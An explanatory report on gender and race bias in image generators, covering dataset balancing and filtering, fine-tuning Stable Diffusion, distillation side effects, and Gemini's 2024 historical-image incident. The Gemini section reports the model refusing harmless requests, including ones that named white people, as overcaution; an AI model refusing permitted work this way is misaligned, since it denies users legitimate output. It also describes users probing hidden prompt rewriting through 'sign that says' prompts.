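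Balancing the data reduced both representation bias and association bias. Representation bias depended mostly on the data the encoder saw last, even if that data made up only 10% of the training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, so brief fine-tuning at the end reduced it less. The researchers also tried to break indirect links, such as one an encoder might make between pilots and men because cockpits look like machines and the data link machines with men. Balancing these related concepts too reduced representation bias further but made association bias worse, probably because the data could not meet so many conditions at once.

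Balanced encoders classified pictures better but were worse at finding the right caption for a picture. Balancing had removed pictures of people, who rarely appear in the classification tests but are in over 40% of the pictures in COCO, one of the caption tests. With cleaner data and a newer type of encoder, this drawback disappeared. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification test, rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the score for finding COCO captions rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. Much of the bias remained, however. The largest gap between men and women for any occupation fell from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of faces, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on more everyday photographs. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is not enough. Their method works with any target mix, and they do not say which to use.

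### Filters that remove places and people

OpenAI wanted its filter to remove explicit material, but developers also filter for quality, and quality filters can change a dataset far more. A common one keeps only images with English captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained some encoders only on images with English captions and others on images from the whole web, with the captions translated into English. The English-only encoders tended to mistake non-Western landmarks for Western ones, and one identified the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto.

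| Training data | Landmarks worldwide | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Half English only, half worldwide | 48.3% | 69.7% |
| Worldwide, translated | 49.5% | 68.2% |

A developer who tested only on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from a few Western countries, would conclude that the English filter improves quality. The filter also widened the accuracy gap between rich and poor homes. On photos of household objects from 63 countries, the English-only encoders were 32.5 points less accurate for the poorest homes than for the richest, compared with 27.4 points for the encoders trained on worldwide data.

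The middle row of the table is a form of reweighting, since the worldwide set already includes the English pairs and the mix gives them more weight. This mix kept about four-fifths of the gain on landmarks, with about a third of the loss on ImageNet. Pouget and colleagues also got a smaller gain on landmarks, with no loss on ImageNet, by training on worldwide data first and then briefly on English data. These tests don't measure the equivalent ability in a generator, such as drawing a Tehran street correctly.

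Another common filter uses CLIP to score how well each caption fits its picture and discards the pairs with low scores. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited this filter on CommonPool, the raw collection of web pictures behind the public benchmark DataComp. They applied it to 12.8 million pairs and kept the top 30%. In a subsample with about 11,000 single-face pictures, a commercial face classifier found 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so women's share fell from about 41% to 38%. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because a group that was already underrepresented lost even more. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than those with other identity words. English captions passed 48% of the time, so their share of the data would have risen from 35.5% to nearly 57%.

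In a rough grouping by race, based on guesses by software, the filter kept pictures of Black people more often than pictures of White people, and pictures of Asian people least often. The audit doesn't show that the filter responds to the people themselves, since some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions.

LAION's creators used the same kind of filter, so the 40.8% share of women among LAION's doctors was measured after CLIP had filtered the data. Restoring "the original distribution" always requires choosing which stage of the process to treat as original.

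### Rebalancing since 2025

Developers of image generators now describe rebalancing as a routine step, but they mostly describe balancing subject matter. *NextFlow* (2026) sorts pictures from uneven sources into topics such as people, animals and food, and resamples them. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes a similar correction based on a large taxonomy. *LongCat-Next* (2026) groups pictures by visual similarity into millions of clusters and draws more often from sparse ones, such as rare plants or scientific instruments. It does this partly because strict filtering for attractive pictures can push a model toward a uniform "AI-style" look. *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes adding new examples of rare objects and styles, some of them synthetic, which avoids repeating the same few pictures. None of these methods balances men and women among CEOs, because a cluster of office portraits can have the right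 weight and still show mostly men.

Text is easier to rebalance because a program can write the missing examples. In counterfactual data augmentation, developers add gender-swapped copies of sentences, such as "she is a surgeon" for "he is a surgeon". *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested this on small language models. The added sentences enlarged the training text by about 59% and stopped the steady growth of bias seen in ordinary training. The models learned some aspects of language more slowly at first but ended close to normal performance. Adding the same number of random duplicates caused the same slowdown but reduced bias little, so the slowdown apparently came from the repetition rather than the gender balance. *Rewriting History* (2025) also reports less gender bias after swapping pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped professions. However, *Context-Aware Counterfactual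 Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) notes that swapped text often weakens a model's language skills. It proposes having a large language model write a fuller context around the swapped sentences.

The side effect OpenAI noticed in 2022 also occurs in filters for text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared four filters on web sentences that at least one of them had flagged. A widely used list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged a slightly higher share of the sentences about cisgender people. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read, although the sample deliberately included many on which the filters disagreed.

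Some filters may be unnecessary. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that large language models with enough computing power do best with no quality filter, and even benefit from nominally poor text. If this also holds for images, the case for English-only and CLIP filters is weaker. OpenAI removed explicit images for safety, not to make the model more capable, so the finding doesn't settle whether to remove them.

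Reweighting during the main training run is possible only for developers who control the data and can pay for the run. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) gives this as a reason to intervene during image generation instead. Developers who have access to a model's weights but not its training data can also fine-tune the finished model on new pictures, including synthetic ones.

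## Stable Diffusion: fine-tuning toward a chosen mix of people

Stable Diffusion's weights are public, so people who had no part in its original training can fine-tune it. Two groups did this to change who appears for prompts such as "a doctor". Shen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, set a numerical target for the mix of people and corrected the model whenever a batch of its pictures missed that target. Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues at the company Runway (2023), in *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, trained the model on a more varied set of pictures. Further training can also change defaults by accident, such as when developers make a model faster.

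### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise that developers added to training pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, removes some of it and repeats. Training uses about 1,000 noise levels, but a fast sampler needs only about 20 steps. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture and decodes it at the end.

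The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. The network that predicts the noise (a U-Net in early versions) uses these vectors at every step. The prompt "a doctor" doesn't specify the person's sex, so it depends on the starting noise and on how far the model leans toward men or women for that prompt. If the sampler adds no further randomness, the same prompt and noise give the same picture, so researchers can compare the pictures they produce before and after fine-tuning.

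### Matching a batch of faces to a target

To train for gender, Shen and colleagues start with a batch of 24 pictures for one prompt. A detector finds the largest face in each picture, and a classifier estimates the probability that it is a woman's. The method draws 24 labels at random from the target distribution, which might be half "woman" and half "man", and pairs them with the pictures so that the faces need to change as little as possible overall. Averaging over the possible draws gives each picture a preferred label and a confidence in that label. The method ignores pictures with a confidence below 0.8.

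If the 24 pictures are ranked from the most female-looking face to the least, and *K* is the number of "woman" labels in a draw, the picture at rank *r* gets "woman" whenever *K* ≥ *r*. For an even target, the probability of this is 0.85 for the tenth picture and 0.73 for the eleventh. Training therefore pushes the first ten pictures toward "woman" and the last ten toward "man", and ignores the four in between. It does this even if all 24 pictures show men.

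For each picture included in the distributional alignment loss, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the preferred label. Any change that raises *p* lowers this loss, so Shen and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original model's picture for the same noise, and another for faces that don't resemble any in a set of real photographs. The first penalty is weakest on the faces that have to change.

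The loss applies to finished pictures, so training has to work out how the model's parameters, θ, affected the result through some 20 steps. If *z*₀ is the finished picture in compressed form and *ε*ₜ is the noise prediction at step *t*, the exact answer is

d*z*₀/dθ = −Σ *A*ₜ *B*ₜ ∂*ε*ₜ/∂θ

*A*ₜ is the step's direct weight in the final picture, and *B*ₜ is the effect of a change at that step on all later steps. *B*ₜ is a product with one factor for each later step, so it can grow exponentially and outweigh everything else. In a test with the exact formula, the loss had not fallen after 1,000 rounds of training. Shen and colleagues replaced both *A*ₜ and *B*ₜ with 1, which leaves −Σ ∂*ε*ₜ/∂θ and treats the input to each step as fixed. The result is no longer the true gradient, but it trains the model well. A full run still took about 48 hours on eight A100 processors.

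### What the tuning changed

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. Their bias score for sex is the gap between the shares of men and women in each prompt's pictures, averaged over all prompts. For race, it is the average gap between the shares of each pair of four groups. Zero means equal shares. The table shows the results of tuning the text encoder. The last column gives CLIP's score for how well the pictures match the prompt.

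| Version | Sex | Race | Sex and race combined | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tuned for sex | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Tuned for race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Tuned for both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

A gap of 0.67 corresponds to a split of about 83 to 17, and one of 0.23 to about 61 to 39. Part of the remaining gap is due to chance, since even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.10 with the test's 60 pictures per prompt. The score is also a stricter measure than the share of men across all prompts, because it is calculated separately for each prompt.

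Correcting one attribute can disturb another. Tuning for race alone raised the gap between men and women from 0.67 to 0.74. Tuning for both sex and race cut the share of people the classifier labelled old from 20.2% to 14.7%. When Shen and colleagues added a target of 25% old people, the model reached 24.8%. The age mix within individual occupations also moved closer to the target; the original model had drawn only old senators. They applied the age target within each group of sex and race, because otherwise the model could have met it by drawing young White women and old Black men.

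The improvement was smaller for prompts that didn't follow the sentence pattern used in training. On 40 captions such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", the score for sex fell from 0.60 to 0.32 and the score for race only from 0.39 to 0.30. For a painting of "woman", the tuned model drew more Asian women but did not draw more Black or Indian women.

The fine-tuned model's pictures match their prompts as well as before, but their quality may still have declined. The lead author compared pictures from both models for 19 prompts from real users and noticed that the fine-tuned model produced some unnatural skin, noisier cartoons and a poorer likeness of the rapper Snoop Dogg. This is one person's impression of a small sample, and the original model also sometimes makes unnatural pictures.

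### Why five soft tokens were enough

A prompt enters the text encoder as tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with its own vector. A soft token is a vector that training can adjust freely, so it need not match any word. Adding five trained soft tokens to the start of every prompt, with the rest of the model unchanged, reduced the score for sex from 0.67 to 0.24. Tuning the text encoder instead did only slightly better, at 0.23.

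Such a small change can work because Stable Diffusion can already draw both women and men. If the encoding of "doctor" no longer leans toward men, different starting noise can produce either sex. *LightFair* (2025) supports this explanation. Across 80 occupations, the more an occupation's encoding favoured pictures of one sex, the more uneven the mix of men and women in the generated pictures. But the U-Net strengthened this lean, so the text encoder is only part of the cause.

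Tuning the U-Net alone gave a score of 0.22, and tuning it together with the text encoder gave 0.17, the best result for sex alone. But tuning the U-Net could spoil skin texture, and it produced some faces that the classifier assigned to one sex but that looked like the other to people. Tuning the U-Net can apparently change the classifier's output through small changes in the pixels, without changing the person shown. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the soft tokens or the text encoder, despite the slightly worse score. Their result is a good reason to have people look at the pictures whenever classifiers are used for both training and scoring, even if, as here, the two classifiers are different.

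### Runway's synthetic training set

Runway's method needs no classifier during training. Esposito and colleagues combined 57 ethnicities and 170 professions with lists of ages, genders, clothes, locations and camera shots. They used GPT-3.5, a language model, to expand the combinations into about 89,000 detailed prompts, split almost evenly between men and women. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger model, generated one image for each prompt. The team then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on the images, once with captions that included ethnicity and gender and once with captions that omitted them.

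The fairness metric, disparate impact, divides the share of a disadvantaged group by the share of the favoured one. A result below 0.8 counts as biased, following a rule of thumb from US employment law. The test used 340 prompts that named neither ethnicity nor gender, with ten pictures for each prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 31% women and 69% men, which gives a disparate impact of 0.45 (0.31/0.69).

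| Model | Women | Women ÷ men | Light skin | Dark ÷ light skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 31% | 0.45 | 81% | 0.22 |
| Tuned, captions name groups | 47% | 0.89 | 57% | 0.55 |
| Tuned, captions omit groups | 61% | 1.57 | 61% | 0.29 |
| SDXL, original | 32% | 0.46 | 91% | 0.08 |
| Tuned, captions name groups | 31% | 0.45 | 85% | 0.16 |
| Tuned, captions omit groups | 38% | 0.61 | 74% | 0.16 |

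Runway's headline gains of 97.7% for gender and 150% for skin tone are the increases in the ratios for Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 0.45 to 0.89 and from 0.22 to 0.55. The 0.8 rule sets a minimum but no maximum, so the version with 61% women passes with a ratio of 1.57, but would fail with 0.64 if the groups were swapped. Neither tuned version of SDXL reached 0.8 on any of these ratios. The metric also pools all the prompts, which can hide a skew within each occupation.

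Half of the people in the training prompts were women, but the share of women in the tuned models' pictures ranged from 31% to 61%. A developer who chooses the mix in the training prompts therefore still has to count the people in the generated pictures to learn the resulting mix. Shen and colleagues' loss function is more complicated, but it corrects the output directly.

In a smaller experiment, changing the training mix changed the skin tones that Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced. Tuning it on 35,600 pictures with equal numbers of light, medium and dark skin tones gave 39% light, 26% medium and 34% dark, which was more even than the result from all 89,000 pictures. Tuning on dark skin alone gave 81% dark. These figures are rough because the software that labelled skin tone agreed with human labels on only 63.4% of 750 pictures, compared with 99.9% for gender.

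People who compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 before and after tuning preferred the tuned model's faces 64.1% of the time and its photorealism 55.1% of the time. The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, hardly changed, from 0.257 to 0.254. The tuned model was the one that overshot to 61% women, so the results don't show whether people would also prefer the more balanced version.

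### What counts as a visible group

Both methods require someone to decide what a group looks like. Shen and colleagues started with the seven racial categories in FairFace, but their classifiers confused some of them, so they merged White, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one group and East and Southeast Asian people into another. The classifiers' limits therefore partly determined what equal shares meant. With the original seven categories, White people would have had a target of about 14%. After the merger, the group that includes them has a target of 25%, which a model could reach with White faces alone.

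Shen and colleagues acknowledge that judging by faces may marginalise people with atypical features, and that fixed categories leave out people of mixed or non-binary identity. Runway included non-binary people in 596 of its 89,000 prompts but measured only men and women.

Runway used ethnicity as a rough proxy for skin tone, though it said that no ethnicity implies a particular skin tone. SDXL generated the training pictures for each of the 57 ethnicities, so the tuned model can pick up any stereotypes in SDXL. The prompt template also offers a choice between "work clothes" and "ethnic clothes", which could reduce cultures to stereotyped dress, and counting men, women and skin tones would not detect this.

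### Faster models with different defaults

Developers often speed up an image model by distillation, in which a fast model learns to reproduce in one to four steps what a slower one does in about 30. *DefaultShift* compared 14 fast models with the slower models they replace. For each prompt, it measures the total variation between the two distributions,

TV = ½ Σ |*P*(*k*) − *Q*(*k*)|

where *P*(*k*) and *Q*(*k*) are the shares of category *k*, such as red cars, in the slow and fast models' pictures. A TV of 0.25 means that a quarter of the pictures would have to change category for the distributions to match. Two samples from the same model also differ by chance, so *DefaultShift* estimates this difference and subtracts it. This makes a large difference to the results. For LCM, a fast version of SDXL, the TV for colour was 0.204 before the subtraction and 0.054 after it.

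The main test covered the colours of 48 kinds of object, including cars, birds and mugs. The adjusted TV was 0.254 for Turbo and 0.060 for Lightning, two other fast versions of SDXL. Changes in common scores for quality and variety each explained less than 5% of the differences in colour shift between objects, so a developer who checked only those scores could easily miss the shift. Human labels for 1,000 of the pictures showed the same division between models with large and small shifts.

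In a smaller test on 32 occupations, *DefaultShift* reports a gender-bias amplification of 0.070 for Turbo, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.035 to 0.113. For LCM and Lightning it was 0.001, with intervals that include zero. A fast version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored −0.026, a slight reduction in bias. Speed alone therefore doesn't make the bias worse, and much depends on the distillation method. A score near zero means that the fast model is about as skewed as the slow one, not that it is fair.

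One possible cause is guidance, a setting that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference. The colours of DMD2, another fast model, shifted in nearly the same direction as SDXL's do when guidance is raised. Guidance also affects the gender of the people shown. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) found that two image models leaned toward women with an empty prompt, so exaggerating the difference from that prediction pushed their pictures toward men. Moving the empty prompt toward men brought the split back toward 50%. A user who raises the guidance to get a sharper picture may therefore also get more men.

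*DefaultShift* also offers a partial repair that selects among pictures without changing the model. The fast model makes 128 candidates for each object. The method discards those below a minimum CLIP score, then picks 32 of the rest whose mix of colours comes closest to the slow model's. Measured by human labels, this reduced the shift by 10.3% for Turbo, 11.7% for DMD2 and 35.1% for FLUX.1 schnell, with no material loss of quality. The gains are limited because selection can't add colours that the fast model rarely produces. Making four times as many pictures also uses up most of the time saved, so the process is about 1.5 times as fast as the slow model instead of nearly seven times.

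The selection test covered only object colours, and its target was the slow model's own default. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) applies a similar idea to people, to make a batch match a specified mix of gender, race or age. Such methods suit someone who needs a set of pictures but are wasteful for a user who wants one.

Two attempts to train the fast model to recover the old colours failed. The TV rose from 0.524 to 0.622 and 0.642, and the pictures matched the prompt less closely. Letting the slow model begin each picture worked better, reducing the TV by 45.9% for Turbo and 29.8% for DMD2 while still taking only about a quarter of the slow model's time. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) achieves something similar without running the slow model each time, by adding a small trained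 component to the first of a fast model's four steps. This raised a measure of visual variety by 48.3%. The paper reports a gain only in variety, which does not necessarily mean a better mix of people.

### Later methods

*LightFair* tunes the text encoder until the encoding of "doctor" is equally far from the average picture of a male doctor and that of a female doctor, which avoids tracing the loss back through every sampling step. The original encoder guides the first quarter of sampling, while the general layout forms, and the tuned one guides the rest. In *LightFair*'s comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method scored 0.18 for racial bias and Shen and colleagues' method scored 0.20, a difference within the margin of error. The original model scored 0.54. *LightFair* needed a quarter of the training effort and kept an automatic aesthetic score at 4.79, about the same as the original's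 4.78, while the older method lowered it to 4.38.

Reinforcement learning also avoids the problem, because it needs only a score for each finished picture. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts the groups in a batch and rewards pictures of the rarer ones. If *n* of the *N* pictures in a batch show a given sex, each of those *n* gets a reward of about log((*N* − *n*)/*n*). In a batch of 20 men and four women, each picture of a woman gets +1.6 and each picture of a man gets −1.6. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this raised a combined score for variety in gender, age and race from 0.52 to 0.68. Ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset of faces raised it to 0.62, but lowered the aesthetic score from 5.79 to 5.34, while reinforcement learning lowered it only to 5.76.

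Chen and colleagues also found that a model can produce varied results for "a person" but much less varied ones when the prompt includes a word such as "professional" or "poor". SDXL had the most varied results of eight models on neutral prompts, with a score of 0.82, but with such words added, its score near the bottom of the range was 0.29. A developer who tuned and tested only the plain prompt would miss the drop.

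*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) rewards a set of pictures for covering every group. For each group, only the picture that represents it best counts, so a first Indian doctor adds much more than a fifth White doctor. If *q* is a group's share and the set has *k* pictures, the chance that the group appears at least once is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. The sum of these chances over all groups is highest when the shares are equal. The table compares methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 200 occupations. Racial balance runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means equal shares of five groups.

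| Method | Racial balance | Image preference score | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.494 | 0.784 | 0.222 |
| FairImagen | 0.516 | 0.731 | 0.152 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.738 | 0.733 | 0.156 |
| Rewards based on counts | 0.561 | 0.784 | 0.222 |
| Onoda and colleagues | 0.771 | 0.793 | 0.225 |

*FairImagen* (2025) and Weak Guidance work without retraining the model. Weak Guidance came close to the best balance, but its pictures matched their prompts much less closely. The count-based rewards follow the design of Chen and colleagues. On a different model, FLUX.1-dev, the new method again had the best balance, but the gain was smaller, from 0.387 to 0.581. All these figures come from automatic labels, and the study had no human evaluation.

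The balance in the table pools all occupations, so it has the same weakness as OpenAI's overall share of men. For a single occupation, all five racial groups appeared in only 19% of the tuned model's batches of 16 pictures, up from 9% before tuning. With equal shares for every prompt, the figure would be 86%, so many occupations evidently still have a narrow default.

Other recent methods are designed for newer models or need fewer labels. *FairFlow* (2026) reports better balance on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 without the severe loss of quality typical of competing methods. *Debias Anything* (2026) defines an attribute by a pair of text prompts, so it needs no labelled pictures of people. It steers batches toward chosen proportions without changing the model, as Fair Diffusion did earlier. These studies use different scales and test prompts, so the methods can't be put in a single ranking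 by their scores.

The choice of training prompts still matters with the newer methods. Onoda and colleagues found that training FLUX.1-dev on occupation prompts improved the balance of men and women in occupations, but training it on prompts about a neutral "person" didn't, because the two kinds of prompt leaned toward opposite sexes. Their method can make a group more common only if the model already draws it. They also warn that equal shares suit prompts that leave appearance open, but not those whose context implies a particular group. A developer who applied the same target to both would over-diversify the second kind, as Google did with Gemini.

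## Gemini in 2024: diversity instructions and historical accuracy

Adding words to users' prompts changes a default much faster than retraining the model. OpenAI did this with DALL·E 2 in July 2022, announcing a technique that applied when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI said only that the technique worked "at the system level". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

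OpenAI published neither of the two rates behind that ratio. If the ratio compares shares of users, at most one in twelve (about 8%) saw diverse people before the change. The share could have risen from 8% to 96%, or only from 1% to 12%.

Users soon exposed the method by ending prompts where a sign's text would begin. If the system then added a word to the end of the prompt, that word could appear on the sign. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A similar request for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes the same test by Andy Baio, whose signs included the words "woman", "Africa" and "Asian".

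An OpenAI spokesperson then told New Scientist that when a prompt described a generic person, the system instructed DALL·E 2 to add a certain race and gender, "with weights based on the world's population". The target mix was therefore the same for every occupation, so about half of the firefighters should have been women.

Offert and Phan object that OpenAI changed the user's words and left the model as it was. That is accurate, and OpenAI's secrecy made the problem worse, because users couldn't tell which parts of a picture came from their own request. The method also depends on recognising when a prompt describes a generic person. The prompt "a pope" doesn't mention race or sex, so a system that only checks whether those details are missing would treat it like "a firefighter".

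### What Gemini drew

Google added image generation to its Gemini app at the start of February 2024, using its Imagen 2 model. About three weeks later, a post on X showed the app's response to a request for a portrait of a Founding Father of America. According to The Washington Post (2024), the four pictures showed a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with dark skin, all in colonial dress. The same account posted pictures of a Black woman as a Viking and an Indian woman as a pope. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) also covered pictures of multiracial German soldiers from 1943. NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* reported that Gemini often refused requests for pictures of white people.

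Conservative commentators accused Google of bias against white people, and a US federal order later cited the incident. Critics with other politics also objected. The Verge, as cited by Ars Technica, argued that such pictures effectively erase the history of race and gender discrimination. For instance, a picture of a diverse Congress in 1800 would hide that women and Black people couldn't serve in it.

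Nobody outside Google knows how often Gemini made these mistakes, because the evidence consists of pictures that people chose to share. Before Google switched the feature off, a Washington Post reporter tried six ordinary prompts, including ones for an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple, and Gemini drew white people for all six. The app apparently showed too little diversity for some ordinary prompts in the same week that it showed too much for historical ones.

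Some of the alleged errors are also debatable. A Black pope is a much weaker example of a factual mistake than a female one. The Catholic Church bars women from becoming pope, but The Washington Post noted that observers saw several Black cardinals from African countries as contenders. The phrase "a pope" also doesn't specify a real pope or a past one. As for Vikings, archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain.

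### What Google confirmed and what outsiders inferred

Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people on 22 February. The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes of the problem in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning failed to account for "cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

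Only the first fault is a problem with a default. Raghavan gave "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of a prompt that Gemini should follow. That prompt states the person's race, so a refusal ignores an explicit instruction. Together, the two faults gave the impression that Gemini wouldn't draw white people at all, though the reporter's six ordinary prompts show that this was false.

Google did not say how the tuning worked and declined to answer The Washington Post's questions. "Tuning" could mean further training, a line in a system prompt or a program that rewrites requests. Ars Technica inferred that Gemini added terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" to prompts before sending them to the image model. Ars Technica based this partly on OpenAI's precedent and partly on a user's claim to have persuaded Gemini to describe the system. That claim is weak evidence because chatbots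 can produce false descriptions of their own instructions.

Margaret Mitchell, former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, suggested two possible mechanisms to The Washington Post. Google might have added words to prompts, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or it might have generated more pictures than it showed, perhaps ten for every four shown, and put those with darker-skinned people first.

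The second mechanism doesn't explain the pictures of the founding fathers well, because reordering can only promote pictures that the model already makes. Even if one in ten of its founding fathers would have been non-white without any added words, which seems generous, the chance of getting at least four among ten pictures would be about 1.3%. A viral post may show an unusual result, but added words explain four non-white founding fathers out of four much more easily. They remain the most likely mechanism, though Google's account doesn't confirm it.

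In *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, Albergotti (2024) first blames errors in fine-tuning and then blames software guardrails on top of the model. These are different causes, and written guardrails would be much quicker to correct than fine-tuning errors.

### How images of people returned

Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024) reported that on 26 February Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said he hoped to restore the feature in the "next couple of weeks, few weeks". Restoring it took about six months. Hassabis also said that Google had applied a well-intended feature "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024).

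The day after Hassabis spoke, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process, and more evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a product fail. Testing may have been the weak point. SiliconANGLE (2024) relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the feature had passed several internal reviews that didn't test all the ways it could go wrong. In April, Google's *Building for our AI future* said the company was standardising launch requirements for AI features and moving its responsible-AI researchers into Google DeepMind, closer to the people who build the models.

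Gemini began generating images of people again in August 2024 with a new model, Imagen 3, but only in English and for paying subscribers. Google's *New in Gemini* credits technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming and "clear product principles". It gives no figures on who appears by default or how often historical images are wrong, so users had to trust that the problem was fixed. In October, Google gave everyone Imagen 3 but still limited images of people to subscribers, according to BGR's *Imagen 3 Image Generation Model Is Now Available All Gemini Users*. Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reports that free accounts began to get them in early 2025.

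OpenAI's products had the opposite problem during the pause. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, tested DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024 and read the longer prompts it generated from theirs. For "a group of rich people", the longer prompt began "A diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some variety of skin tone. For "rich people", the longer prompt didn't mention diversity. All 20 pictures of "a successful person" showed someone who looked white, male and young. The words "a group of" seemed to trigger the diversity instruction, so a small change in wording could prevent this.

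### DoFaiR: diversity instructions applied to history

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used a benchmark called DoFaiR to measure how much diversity instructions reduce accuracy on average, which can't be judged from viral pictures. It tested DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2, but couldn't include Gemini because Google had switched the feature off.

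DoFaiR has 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about sex. Each case pairs a group of people with a historical event since 1700 and lists which races or sexes were present and which were most common. GPT-4o proposed the events and then labelled them using passages from Wikipedia. Two annotators checked 130 cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

For each case, the researchers asked for a picture of representative people's faces in the event, with or without a diversity instruction. One instruction added "from diverse racial groups". Another added that all individuals could belong to the group "irrespective of their skin color or races". A FairFace classifier then labelled the faces using all seven of its racial categories.

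The main accuracy score is the share of the seven categories that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. If only white people took part in an event and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, the score is 5/7, or 71%, because the picture correctly includes white people and correctly leaves out four other groups. A second score measures excess variety, which is the number of groups shown minus the number actually present, divided by seven. In this example it is (3 − 1)/7, or 29%. The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, since a picture with two wrong groups still gets 71%.

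The table gives the results for race in DALL·E 3 with the "irrespective" instruction. In the last three rows, a language model works on the prompt first.

| Prompt | Most common group | Groups present | Excess variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 77.4% | 64.9% | 19.0% |
| Diversity instruction | 72.2% | 56.4% | 31.0% |
| Plus step-by-step reasoning | 79.1% | 62.9% | 23.5% |
| Plus facts from the model's memory | 77.1% | 60.9% | 26.3% |
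| Plus facts from Wikipedia | 81.1% | 69.5% | 14.4% |

The instruction lowered accuracy on the groups present by 8.5 percentage points and raised the average excess from about 1.3 groups per picture to 2.2. The other instruction had nearly the same effect. Accuracy fell less for Stable Diffusion, by between 3 and 5 points.

Even without an instruction, DALL·E 3 showed more than one extra group per picture, but some of these may have been classifier errors. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins*, checked the FairFace classifier on a sample of 100 generated images and found an error rate of about 20% for race and 2% for sex. With a 20% error rate, a picture of five white faces has a 67% chance of at least one wrong race label, which could add a race that isn't in the picture. OpenAI's prompt revision may also have added some variety to the baseline. The comparison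 between rows is more reliable because the same classifier labelled all of them.

Wan and colleagues' main results are an 11% fall in accuracy and a 182% rise in divergence from the real level of diversity. The 182% is an average of four increases for DALL·E 3. The two for race are about 50% and 63%, while the two for sex are above 300%, mainly because the starting value was only 5.2%. One of the rows for sex also repeats Stable Diffusion's results exactly on all four measures, which looks like a copying error. The figures for race are therefore a better guide to how much diversity instructions increase divergence.

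More variety didn't always reduce accuracy. The instructions increased variety in 54.7% of the cases about race, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all the race cases. Many historical groups were racially mixed. DoFaiR lists more than two races per case on average, so an all-white picture would often be wrong too.

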